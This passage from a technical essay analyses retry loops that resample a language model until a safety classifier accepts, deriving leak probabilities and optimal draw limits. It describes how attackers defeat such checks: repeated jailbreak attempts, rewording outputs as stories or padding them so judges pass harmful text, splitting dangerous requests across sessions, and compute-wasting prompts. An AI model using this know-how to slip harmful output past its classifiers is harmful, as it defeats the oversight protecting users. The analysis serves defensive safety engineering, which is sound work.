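An operator can look for this kind of tail in its own logs. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied repeated attempts by language models at mathematics problems and by attackers on chatbots. The chance that every attempt at a single problem fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over many problems often shrinks much more slowly. They prove that if the density of single-attempt success probabilities p near zero is proportional to p^(γ−1), the average failure rate after K attempts falls as K^(−γ).

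In the safety loop, a success is an accepted draw, so the failure rate after K attempts is the share of requests that reach the fallback. If the loop has no limit, the expected number of draws is the sum of these shares over K = 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is finite only if γ is greater than 1. So if doubling an already large K cuts the fallback share by no more than half, the average number of draws without a limit is probably infinite.

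Whether real traffic behaves this way is uncertain. Schaeffer and colleagues found heavy tails near zero for Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and for several commercial chatbots on 159 harmful prompts. But in the chatbot data a success was a harmful answer, so the tail contains prompts that rarely get unsafe completions. The number of draws the loop needs depends on the opposite end of the distribution, where safe completions are rare.

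A small trial will tend to miss the prompts that need the most draws. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries rises predictably as the set grows, and their forecasts held for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The lowest s an operator encounters should therefore keep falling as traffic increases.

### Why drawing again does not undo an attack

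Every token's probability depends on the prompt, so changing the prompt can change the probability of every completion. Safety training works largely by making the model likely to begin its answer to a harmful request with a refusal. If an attack makes those openings unlikely, the model tends to start complying and usually continues. The safe-completion probability s is then the small probability left for refusals and other harmless replies.

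Each retry uses the same prompt, so it samples from the same distribution however many draws have already failed. A retry is safe 98% of the time on the ordinary prompt, but only 1% of the time on the attacked prompt.

Even ordinary rewording of a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a separate model paraphrase each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to defeat safety training, and estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each version. For one request about spreading prejudice, the worst paraphrase raised this chance from 0.0002 to 0.45 on Qwen2.5-7B and from about one in eight million to 0.28 on Llama-3.1-8B.

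The researchers used importance sampling because the chances were too small to measure by counting. This method draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weights each by how likely the original model was to write it. The worst of 25 estimates tends to be too high by chance, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest paraphrases produced harmful answers sooner.

These shifts have a large effect on safety but add few draws. With the error rates of the running examples, a fall in s from 0.9998 to 0.55 raises the expected number of draws only from 1.05 to 1.90. The number rises steeply only as s approaches zero, as the table shows for r = 0.05 and b = 0.01. The last column gives the expected number of draws for a classifier that never accepts an unsafe completion.

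| s | Expected draws, no limit | Expected draws, K = 10 | Requests that reach the fallback, K = 10 | Expected draws, no limit, if b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.07 | Almost none | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 0.1% | 2.11 |
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 33% | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 51.5 | 9.2 | 82% | 105 |
| 0.001 | 91.4 | 9.5 | 90% | 1,053 |
| 0 | 100 | 9.6 | 90% | Never stops |

As s goes to zero, a approaches b and the expected number of draws approaches 1/b, which is 100 here. The model then writes nothing safe, so the loop can end only when the classifier passes an unsafe output by mistake. A more accurate classifier makes an unlimited loop run longer before this happens, taking 1,000 draws on average if b is 0.001 instead of 0.01.

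*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), a DeepMind study, describes a version of rejection sampling with a minimum acceptance rate ε, which deliberately gives even texts that fail the threshold a small chance of passing. This caps the expected number of draws at 1/ε, just as an accidental false pass rate does. The minimum was meant to limit how much the filter could worsen the model's predictions of ordinary text. For a text of n tokens, the increase in loss per token is at most −(ln ε)/n. Lowering ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ only doubles that bound, but it raises the cap on expected draws from 10,000 to 100 million.

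### How often a repeated request gets a different answer

Without an attack, s is usually high but seldom exactly 1. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five open models and drew 10,000 answers to each request at a temperature of 1.0. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding, but gave at least one to 74.0% of them over 10,000 draws. For Phi-4 the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%, and for Olmo-3-7B from 0.3% to 17.9%.

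Over 10,000 draws per request, a judge that wrongly labelled one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests, even if the model never wrote anything harmful. The figures after 10,000 draws may therefore be too high, though the gap between models suggests that judging error does not fully explain them.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much the choice of judge can matter. They sent Llama 2-7B each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with the same wording, at a temperature of 0.8. A language-model judge found at least one unsafe answer for half of the requests. A simpler test, which counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as unsafe, flagged at least one answer for all 50, partly because it counted the incoherent or unrelated text the model sometimes produced. If every request had the same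 chance of an unsafe answer, the language-model judge's result would imply a chance of about 0.7% per draw.

Some of the label changes in Larsen's experiment were only shifts between a refusal and a partial answer. Grouping partial answers with full compliance cut the average share of prompts with mixed labels from 24.9% to 17.8%, and grouping them with refusals cut it to 11.4%. Larger models may be more consistent than the small ones in that experiment.

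Larsen also estimated how many times a user would have to make a harmful request before a model fully complied. The median was two, and five attempts were enough in 69% of cases. But these figures cover only the 454 combinations of prompt and model, out of about 3,500, that fully complied at least once in 20 replies.

Tests with few samples per prompt miss much of this variation. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found harmful responses at every temperature tested, and concluded that three or fewer samples per prompt underestimate the failure rate. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), several models had no failures on a large majority of prompts when tested at temperature 0 with three samples per prompt. That result is compatible with failure rates of several per cent,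 since a prompt with a 5% chance of failure passes three independent tests 86% of the time.

Failure rates of this size barely increase the number of draws the loop needs. A prompt on which one draw in 100 is unsafe has s = 0.99 and needs about 1.06 draws. The risk is that some of the unsafe draws pass the classifier, and how often this happens determines the leak probability.

### How often attacks succeed with and without classifiers

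Attacks make s much lower. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's researchers assembled attempts to extract information about chemical weapons from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They discarded any attempt that failed even on a version of the model trained only to be helpful, so the rest were selected to be strong. Of the held-out attempts, 86% succeeded against the normal, safety-trained model. Fewer than 5% succeeded when classifiers checked both the prompt and the output.

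The researchers also tested the effect of each layer on a random tenth of the queries from a bug-bounty programme, which paid outsiders to find weaknesses. About 16% of these attacks worked on the helpful-only model and 14% on the safety-trained one. Adding a prompt classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The researchers suspect the starting rates were low because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the defences.

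The comparison does not include an output classifier without a prompt classifier, so it cannot show how well the output check would work alone. It does give a rough indication of b, because adding the output classifier cut successful attacks from 2% to 0.5%, so it let through roughly a quarter of the harmful answers that had got past the first check. These figures are rounded and cover only attacks that had already survived one classifier, and the rate over all harmful answers is probably lower. Even so, a quarter is far above the 1% in the running example. With b = 0.25 and s close to zero, an unlimited loop would stop after about four draws, but only because the check passes so many harmful answers.

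These systems did not retry, so their success rates are for one attempt per request. A retry loop with the same classifiers would give an attack more chances to succeed.

### Why an attack success rate is not the same as 1 − s

An attack success rate and s usually measure different things, so a success rate of 86% does not imply that s = 0.14 on every attacked prompt.

Many studies count an attack as successful if any of several attempts works. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts.

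Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in a published comparison of two attacks with success rates of 89% and 31%. The original researchers had generated 392 responses to each request and judged the most promising one to get the 89% figure, but had generated only one response per request to get the 31% figure. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B, at a temperature of 2.0 and with no attack, at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests.

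A rate based on one attempt per request is closer to 1 − s, but it still averages over prompts, and the number of draws the loop needs depends on how s varies among them. Suppose 86% of single attempts succeed. If every prompt has s = 0.14, an unlimited loop with the error rates of the running examples needs 7 draws on average. If the model always complies with 86% of the prompts and always refuses the other 14%, the loop needs 86 draws on average. With K = 10, the fallback handles 22% of requests in the first case and 78% in the second.

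Real data show this kind of variation. In the bug-bounty programme, four reports answered the hardest of the ten target questions, while more than 30 answered the easiest. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 answers per prompt under many settings. The average success rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but individual prompts changed. As the temperature rose, some became less likely to produce a harmful answer, while others went from almost no chance to a small one.

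The judge can also distort the rate. If it detects a share T of the true successes and wrongly counts a share F of the failures as successes, the expected measured rate is Tα + F(1 − α), where α is the true rate. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system's outputs. In an extreme case, Nguyen and colleagues measured a success rate of 96.0% for one family of attacks when they checked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when they used a language-model judge. Many of the answers avoided the standard refusal phrases but didn't help with the request.

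Cunningham and colleagues report 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 test queries against Anthropic's earlier classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the version that reads prompt and output together. These rates measure how hard it is to find a working attack strategy. Someone who already has one can send it every time, and s on that prompt may be close to zero.

Estimating s or a for a particular prompt takes many draws from it. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Redwood Research estimated each prompt's acceptance probability from 100 completions, because a simple pool of accepted completions contains too few from the prompts that rarely pass. A hundred draws can still be too few for the hardest prompts. On the attacked prompt, all 100 would fail the check 14% of the time, and the estimate of a would be zero.

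### Deliberately running up the cost

Some attackers may want to waste the operator's compute, which they can do without getting an unsafe answer. A prompt uses all K draws whenever the classifier rejects every one, even if the base model's outputs are all safe.

The damage depends mainly on K. Suppose 1% of requests are hostile requests of this kind and the rest resemble the ordinary prompt. The hostile requests then use about 9% of all draws when K = 10 and nearly half when K = 100.

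An attacker can also make each draw take more time or computation. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow AI systems down, describes one that increased response time more than 250-fold. Another made reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, use up to 46 times as much computation on that text while still answering correctly. If every output from such a prompt also failed the check, a loop with K = 10 would make ten of these draws and use up to 460 times as much computation on reasoning text as one normal draw.

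An operator can limit the computation per request by capping both the length of each completion and the number of draws. Usage limits that count only requests track neither, since a request that ends in a one-line refusal may have required ten long completions. Counting every generated token against the user's allowance, including those in discarded drafts, would make that computation visible.

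## What an accepted output guarantees when the classifier makes errors

If the classifier never accepts an unsafe completion (b = 0), the loop never delivers one, because every completion that passes the check is safe, and so is the fixed refusal that the system returns when nothing passes. This holds for every prompt and every draw limit, however rarely the base model writes something safe. It also holds if the classifier rejects many safe completions, although the system then wastes draws and returns the refusal more often.

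Real classifiers pass some unsafe completions, so an accepted completion is only probably safe. The probability that it is safe depends on the prompt as much as on the classifier.

### The unsafe share of accepted outputs

Suppose the base model answers the attacked prompt 10,000 times. About 9,900 of the completions are unsafe, and the classifier wrongly accepts 1% of them, or 99. It also accepts 95 of the 100 safe ones. Of the 194 completions that pass, 51% are unsafe. If the model answers the ordinary prompt 10,000 times, only 200 completions are unsafe. Two of them pass, along with 9,310 safe ones, so about 1 accepted output in 4,700 is unsafe.

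Bayes' rule gives the same result for any values:

P(unsafe | accepted) = P(accepted | unsafe) × P(unsafe) / P(accepted) = (1 − s)b / a

Written as odds, the formula separates the base model's part from the classifier's:

odds that an accepted output is unsafe = [(1 − s) / s] × [b / (1 − r)]

The first factor is the odds that a draw is unsafe before any check. The second is 0.01/0.95, or 1/95, on both example prompts, so the check divides the odds by 95. The odds fall from 99:1 to about 1:1 on the attacked prompt, and from 1:49 to about 1:4,700 on the ordinary one.

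False rejections also raise the unsafe share of accepted outputs. If the harmful wording of the attacked prompt leads the classifier to reject 95% of the base model's refusals (r = 0.95), that share rises from 51% to 95%. Moving the threshold changes b and r together, and the ROC curve traces all the available pairs. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the shape of this curve determines how accurate rejection sampling and best-of-N are on any single problem.

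### The leak probability with a draw limit

For the loop to leak on draw i, the first i − 1 draws must fail, and draw i must be unsafe and pass. The chance of this is (1 − a)^(i−1) (1 − s)b. Adding the chances for all K draws gives

P(leak) = (1 − (1 − a)^K)(1 − s)b / a

The expected number of draws is [1 − (1 − a)^K] / a, so the leak probability is the expected number of draws multiplied by (1 − s)b, the chance that any one draw is unsafe and passes. The loop never makes more than K draws, which gives a simple bound:

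P(leak) ≤ K(1 − s)b

Iyengar (2026) proves the matching formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* for the chance that a system submits a correct answer to a mathematics or programming problem. The system draws all K candidates and picks at random among those that pass, which gives the same result as returning the first one that passes.

| Draw limit, K | Ordinary prompt: leak | Attacked prompt: leak | Attacked prompt: safe completion delivered | Attacked prompt: fallback | Attacked prompt: bound on the leak |
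|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0200% | 0.99% | 0.95% | 98.1% | 0.99% |
| 10 | 0.0215% | 9.1% | 8.7% | 82.2% | 9.9% |
| 100 | 0.0215% | 43.8% | 42.1% | 14.1% | 99% |
| No limit | 0.0215% | 51.0% | 49.0% | 0 | None |

On the ordinary prompt, retrying raises the very small risk of delivering an unsafe completion by about 7%, because nearly every request ends after one or two draws. On the attacked prompt, a system allowed ten draws delivers an unsafe completion about nine times as often as a system allowed one. This is because users receive a completion instead of a refusal more often, while the unsafe share of delivered completions stays at 51% in every row for that prompt.

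The bound is close to the true value when K is much smaller than 1/a, which is about 52 here. By K = 100, it is too loose to be useful.

### Why missing 1% does not mean leaking 1%

The false pass rate, b, is the fraction of unsafe completions that the classifier accepts. The leak probability is the fraction of requests that return an unsafe completion. With a single draw, the leak probability is (1 − s)b, where s is the probability that a completion is safe, so it is at most b. An ordinary output filter that misses 1% of unsafe text therefore leaks on at most 1% of requests.

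Retrying removes that limit. A filter stops when the classifier correctly rejects an unsafe completion, but the loop draws another, which may be unsafe and pass by mistake. On the attacked prompt with K = 10, the classifier checks 9.2 completions on average. Almost all are unsafe, and each unsafe one has about a 1% chance of passing.

For a given b, the leak probability is highest when s is zero, where it equals 1 − (1 − b)^K. With b = 0.01, this is 9.6% for ten draws and 63% for a hundred. An operator who knew b for every prompt could use this as a guarantee, but usually nobody does. Some acceptance rules avoid this problem by using a bound that doesn't require a classifier.

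Repeated sampling also collects a judge's errors when researchers test attacks on language models. *Best-of-N* is also the name of an attack that sends many slightly altered copies of a harmful request and looks for a reply that a judge, usually another language model, labels harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this attack with up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks based on the judge's labels, but the lowest after a correction for harmless replies that the judge had labelled harmful. Sampling until a safety classifier accepts an output similarly collects harmful text that the classifier mislabels as safe.

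### The false pass rate varies by prompt

Developers usually measure b once, over a test set, but it can change with the style of the text. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four open safety judges on 100 model responses, half of them unsafe. The judges missed between 2% and 50% of the unsafe ones. A language model then rewrote the responses as stories, and human annotators confirmed that the safety labels still held. The miss rate rose from 12% to 36% for one judge and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard, which had been the most accurate. For LLaMA Guard it fell from 4% to 2%.

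There were only 50 unsafe responses, so WildGuard's change amounts to five texts. But a change of that size would greatly increase the leak probability in a loop. If b on the attacked prompt rose from 0.02 to 0.12 and r stayed at 0.05, the leak probability with K = 10 would rise from 17% to 69%.

The story style was not chosen to fool the judges, but when Eiras and colleagues deliberately added harmless text around the harmful content, one judge passed every unsafe response. An attacker who can influence how the model words its answer may therefore raise b and lower s. At b = 0.25, the rough figure from Anthropic's bug-bounty results, the attacked prompt would leak 25% of the time with one draw and 91% of the time with ten.

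Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares four judges with human labels on outputs from four open models under several attacks. On harmful requests with no attack wording, one judge correctly labeled 45% of the outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Guessing would score 50%, since the researchers balanced harmful and harmless outputs for this test.

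The human labellers behind those scores saw only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals and left the harder cases, so the scores are not error rates over everything a model writes. But a loop can reach these harder cases more often than a single check does, because it keeps sampling until something passes.

### When errors on similar completions are correlated

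The leak formula multiplies chances as if each check were independent of the others. It is exact if s, r and b are the rates for the particular prompt and each draw uses fresh randomness, because every draw then has the same chance of being unsafe and passing, whatever happened to the earlier ones. Completions for the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so a classifier that misses one is likely to miss the next, but this is already included in b, which is close to 1 for a prompt if the classifier misses nearly all the unsafe completions it produces.

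The formula gives wrong results when someone uses one average b for many prompts. For example, two classifiers could each have an average false pass rate of 1% over a large set of prompts that all have s = 0.01. The first has b = 0.01 on every prompt. The second has b = 1 on one prompt in a hundred, where it accepts every unsafe output, and b = 0 on the rest.

| | b = 0.01 on every prompt | b = 1 on 1% of prompts, 0 on the rest |
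|---|---|---|
| Average leak, K = 1 | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| Average leak, K = 10 | 9.1% | 0.99% |
| Average leak, K = 100 | 43.8% | 0.99% |
| Leak on the worst prompt, K = 1 | 0.99% | 99% |

A test with one draw per prompt gives the same average for both classifiers. Retrying makes the first much less safe on average but barely affects the second, which already fails on its bad prompts at the first draw. More generally, when every prompt has the same s and r, putting the average b into the formula may overstate the average leak but never understates it. However, the second classifier is no safer against an attacker who finds one of its bad prompts, because that prompt works almost every time.

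Real judges make some of the same errors. Iyengar analysed 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems and found that a third of them were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously about a type of request but disagreed with the human labels. Agreement between classifiers is therefore weak evidence that an output is safe.

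The exact leak formula requires the draws to be independent. For example, if a cache returned the first completion every time and the classifier always gave it the same verdict, K attempts would leak no more often than one. Without independence, the rule (1 − s)b / a still describes a single draw. The bound K(1 − s)b also holds, for the same reason as the bound Ks on finding a safe completion. It only requires every draw to have the same chance of being unsafe and passing.

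### What an average over traffic hides

An operator's overall leak rate can be low even when a few prompts leak often. In the earlier mix of 99% ordinary and 1% attacked requests, with K = 10, about 1 request in 890 leaks. The attacked requests cause 81% of those leaks, and someone sending the attacked prompt gets an unsafe completion about 1 time in 11.

Averaging the inputs gives an even more misleading answer. The mean of s over this traffic is 0.970, and with that value the leak formula gives 1 leak in 3,100 requests, less than a third of the true rate. The estimate is too low because the loop makes most of its retries on the prompts where s is lowest.

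The classifier's error rates can also vary with the task. Iyengar found that a language model judging proposed code changes in software-engineering tasks was more lenient on easy issues. Letting the judge's error rates vary by issue cut the average error in forecasts of the system's success from 5.35 to 2.74 percentage points.

### Repeated requests add up

The leak probability describes one request, but users can send as many as the operator allows. If each request has a leak probability L, the chance of at least one leak in M independent requests is

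1 − (1 − L)^M

Someone who sends the attacked prompt ten times to a system with K = 10 has a 61% chance of receiving at least one unsafe completion, compared with 44% for a single request with K = 100. Both cases allow at most 100 draws, but the loop stops as soon as it accepts a safe completion, and an attacker who receives one can ask again.

Limiting the system to one draw per request slows leaks but does not prevent them. With K = 1, the attacker needs 70 requests for an even chance of a leak, compared with eight when K = 10. In either case, the expected number of leaks is the total number of draws on the prompt times (1 − s)b, or about one leak for every 101 draws. Limiting how many draws each user can trigger therefore controls the accumulated risk more directly than limiting requests.

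An attacker can also reword the prompt between requests. Each version has its own s and b, so the attacker is in effect searching for a prompt on which both the model and the classifier fail.

The risk to ordinary users grows slowly with the number of requests. A person who sends 1,000 requests like the ordinary prompt has about a 19% chance of receiving at least one unsafe completion, and a service that handles a million such requests would deliver about 215 unsafe completions.

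### Harm that the classifier's standard leaves out

Developers measure b against labels, which may not follow the standard the operator intends to enforce. Suppose 2% of unsafe completions belong to a category the labels omit, and the classifier accepts all of these and 1% of the rest. The measured b is then 1%, but the true b is almost 3%. On the attacked prompt with K = 10, the leak probability is 25%, not the 9% that the measured b implies.

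Reasonable people can also disagree about what counts as harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the labellers counted a response as harmful if it showed intent to comply with a harmful request, even if its instructions would not work. A developer who cares only about usable instructions would label many of the same outputs as safe, and so would measure different values of s, r and b.

More sampling cannot correct a check that tests for the wrong thing. In mathematical problem solving, for example, automatic graders usually compare only the final answer with the correct one, so they accept solutions that reach it through faulty reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who reviewed the reasoning step by step found such solutions across all the models and problem sets studied. Using more compute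 for sampling did not significantly reduce their frequency.

Answers can also be harmful in combination. A user might split a dangerous procedure into questions that each look like ordinary chemistry. If every answer is acceptable on its own, s is 1 for every request and the formula gives a leak probability of zero, yet the user can assemble the procedure from the replies. Passing the earlier conversation to the classifier helps only if that conversation contains the other pieces, which it will not if the user asks for them in separate sessions or from separate accounts.

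### Evidence from code that passes weak tests

In programming, researchers can measure directly how often an accepted output is wrong, because stricter tests can expose errors that the first tests missed. Stroebl and colleagues did this with HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems. They used the original unit tests as the check and the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ to determine which programs were correct. At a temperature of 0.8, they collected at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval+ and at least 50 on MBPP+, then calculated how many of the programs that passed the original tests also passed the larger suites.

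That fraction is the highest accuracy a model can reach by resampling until a program passes, even with unlimited compute. On any one problem, more draws raise the chance that some program passes, but the first to pass is as likely to be wrong after 500 failures as after none. Iyengar found the same limit when simulating an imperfect check on mathematics problems with 10,000 sampled answers each.

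Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models failed the larger suites more often. Even with unlimited retries, several models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. Much of the gap came from problems with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ problems and 128 of 321 MBPP+ problems, more than a tenth of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

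This finding concerns the share of accepted programs that are wrong, the counterpart of the unsafe share. However, Iyengar also found that a given wrong program was less likely to pass if it came from a weaker model. The pass rate for wrong programs, the counterpart of b, was 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o, and it rose with ability across 17 models. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, likewise found that language-model judges catch weak models' mistakes in mathematics and other reasoning tasks more easily than strong models'.

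The two results are consistent under Bayes' rule. Suppose a weak model writes a correct program 10% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time, and their wrong programs pass the tests at the rates Iyengar measured. If each model writes 1,000 programs, 100 correct ones and about 14 wrong ones from the weak model pass, so 12% of its passing programs are wrong. From the strong model, 900 correct ones and 31 wrong ones pass, so only 3% are wrong. The weak model has the larger share of wrong programs among those that pass because it writes so few correct ones.

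Programs accepted on later attempts are more often wrong, because hard problems need more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues built a simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+ in which 58% of problems are easy and 42% are hard. Each attempt solves an easy problem 87% of the time and a hard one 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. In this model, 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% on the second and 63% on the fifth. Extra attempts can therefore do more harm than good, even ignoring the compute they use.

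### What carries over to safety

The ceiling applies to any check that sometimes accepts a bad output, whatever the subject, because it follows from Bayes' rule. The effect of late acceptances also carries over. In the traffic with 1% attacked requests, 0.03% of completions accepted on the first draw are unsafe, compared with 2% on the third and 46% on the fifth. The share rises because nearly all the ordinary requests have been answered by the fifth draw.

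The link with ability is less likely to transfer. Safety training and the attack largely determine how often a model writes something safe, so a model that is weak at programming may still refuse reliably. The rise in b with stronger models is more likely to transfer, because a stronger model may write harmful text that is harder to recognise. Iyengar found a similar pattern with reward models that score mathematics answers. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter model. After the thresholds were reset so that the two models' correct answers passed equally often, only 9 of 19 did. An operator who replaces the base model should therefore measure the classifier's errors again, even if the classifier has not changed.

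The programming study was also simpler than a deployed safety check. The researchers excluded problems where the tests rejected correct programs, whereas a safety classifier rejects some safe completions, so more completions must be sampled before one passes. Nobody had written the problems to trick the tests. The researchers could also use a larger test suite to identify incorrect programs, while deciding whether a reply is harmful usually takes human judgement.

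Refusing a harmful request is the right result, whereas in programming, returning no program leaves the user's problem unsolved. On the attacked prompt, going from one draw to ten raises the chance of a safe completion from 1% to 9%, but many of those safe completions would be refusals. The extra draws therefore give the user little that the fallback would not, and they raise the leak probability by about as much as the chance of a safe completion.

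## How many draws to allow before refusing

The best draw limit depends on what each outcome is worth to the operator. Let B be the value of a safe answer, C the loss from a leak, and c the loss from each draw, which from here on covers both generating and checking the completion. B and C are measured relative to the fallback refusal, which has a value of 0.

### When another draw is worth making

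One draw delivers a safe completion with probability s(1 − r) and an unsafe one with probability (1 − s)b. Its net value is

v = s(1 − r)B − (1 − s)bC − c

Another draw is therefore worth making if

s(1 − r)B > (1 − s)bC + c

This condition does not depend on the number of past rejections, so an operator who knows s can ignore that number. The total value of a loop with limit K is v times the expected number of draws, which increases with K. The best choice is therefore no limit when v is positive and a limit of zero when v is negative.

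Suppose B = 1, C = 100 and c = 0.01, so the operator would give up 100 safe answers to prevent one leak. A draw is worth 0.90 on the ordinary prompt and −0.99 on the attacked one. With the same classifier, the break-even value of s is about 0.52. An operator who could tell the two prompts apart would keep drawing on the ordinary prompt until something passed, and would refuse the attacked prompt without drawing. A limit such as two or ten makes sense only because the operator can't tell which kind of prompt the system has received.

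### Rejections as evidence of an attack

The classifier rejects 6.88% of draws on the ordinary prompt and 98.06% on the attacked one. By Bayes' rule, each rejection multiplies the odds that the prompt is attacked by 0.9806/0.0688, or about 14. If 1% of prompts are attacked, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise quickly:

| Rejections so far | Chance that the prompt is attacked | Net value of the next draw |
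|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.88 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 67% | −0.37 |
| 3 | 97% | −0.93 |

One rejection is weak evidence because ordinary prompts are so common. Two are enough to make an attack the likelier explanation.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, observed the same effect in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed to produce at least one answer that passed an automatic checker and one that failed. Human experts reviewed a sample of the passing answers and judged 28% wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. The error rates reported by two language-model judges also rose with the number of attempts but were much lower, at most 24.4% in the hardest group. An operator who audits late acceptances with another model may therefore underestimate how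 many are bad.

If the system doesn't store rejections between requests, someone who receives the fallback can send the same prompt again, and the new loop will start from a 1% chance of attack. If it stored the two earlier rejections, the loop would start at 67% and, with these values, the system would refuse at once.

### Deriving the stopping rule

Let q be the current chance that the prompt is attacked. The next draw is worth making if

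(1 − q) × 0.901 > q × 0.9905

which holds when q is below 47.6%. That allows a second draw, when q is 13%, but not a third, so the best limit is K = 2.

This rule compares stopping now with making exactly one more draw. In general, it can stop too early, because an unattractive next step may lead to a much better one. According to *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a textbook chapter on optimal stopping, the one-step rule is optimal if the horizon is finite and the problem is monotone. A problem is monotone if, once the rule's condition for stopping is met, it stays met at every later stage whatever happens next. The loop with two kinds of prompt is monotone because an acceptance ends the loop and a rejection only makes an attack more likely.

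*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reaches a related result for a model that can abandon an answer partway through. Deciding at every token whether to stop has an advantage over deciding at one fixed token, although waiting until a fixed later token can help when an answer starts poorly and then recovers. The retry loop has no such recovery, because further rejections cannot restore confidence in the prompt.

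The condition could fail if the classifier rejected answers to some harmless prompts more often than answers to attacked ones. A long run of rejections would then be evidence that the prompt was harmless. With s = 0.98, this requires a false rejection rate above 98% on those prompts, so each further draw would have less than a 2% chance of delivering a safe answer.

The best limit falls as attacks become more common or leaks more costly. The table keeps B = 1 and c = 0.01.

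| Share of attacked prompts | Best K, C = 10 | Best K, C = 100 | Best K, C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 1% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A limit of zero means refusing every request, which suggests that the operator needs a better classifier or a safer base model before offering the service. If 1% of prompts are attacks, the limit falls to zero once C exceeds about 3,070.

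Errors in these estimates matter little, since a tenfold change in either one moves the limit by only one draw. The compute used per draw matters even less. With C = 100 and 1% of prompts attacked, c would have to reach about two-thirds of the value of a safe answer before the best limit fell from two to one. Further draws are unattractive more because they risk a leak than because they use compute.

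A higher false rejection rate raises the best limit, because rejections from a classifier that often rejects safe text are weaker evidence of an attack. If r is 0.2 on both prompts, the chance of an attack after two rejections is 17%, and the best limit is three. If r is 0.5, the chance is under 4% and the best limit is six. An operator who reduces the classifier's false rejection rate should therefore consider lowering K.

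### Refusals that pass the check

The base model's own refusals count as safe, but they are worth less than B and often no more than the fallback. If a fraction u of the safe completions that pass are useful answers and the rest are refusals worth 0, the first term of v becomes s(1 − r)uB.

With C = 100, this barely affects the attacked prompt, where the value of a draw falls from −0.99 to −1.00. It matters more when leaks are less harmful. If C = 0.5 and there is no penalty for drawing, the original formula implies drawing forever on the attacked prompt, because 0.0095 is greater than 0.00495. But if all the safe completions are refusals, even one draw is a mistake because there is nothing to gain.

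### The optimal number of attempts in programming

Stroebl and colleagues measured the best limit directly by penalizing wrong programs. They used 200 programs per model for each HumanEval problem and, for every K up to 200, took the first program that passed the original unit tests within K attempts. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and finding no passing program earned 0. They repeated the calculation 1,000 times with the programs in a different random order, and subtracted nothing for compute.

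The best number of attempts was often below ten. With a penalty of 4 for each wrong program, it was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models shown in the main results. With a high enough penalty, it was zero, because the harm from a weak model's wrong programs outweighed the benefit of its correct ones.

The result varied considerably between models. The share of wrong programs rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B, but more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models. Their best K was therefore much higher, especially when wrong programs carried a small penalty. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference, so it is risky to borrow a limit from another system.

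The stopping rule explains why the limits can be so low. In Stroebl and colleagues' simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, one rejection raises the chance that a problem is hard from 42% to 83%. Under the rule, the best limit is three attempts when the penalty for a wrong program is 0.7, two at a penalty of 1, one at 2, and zero at 10.

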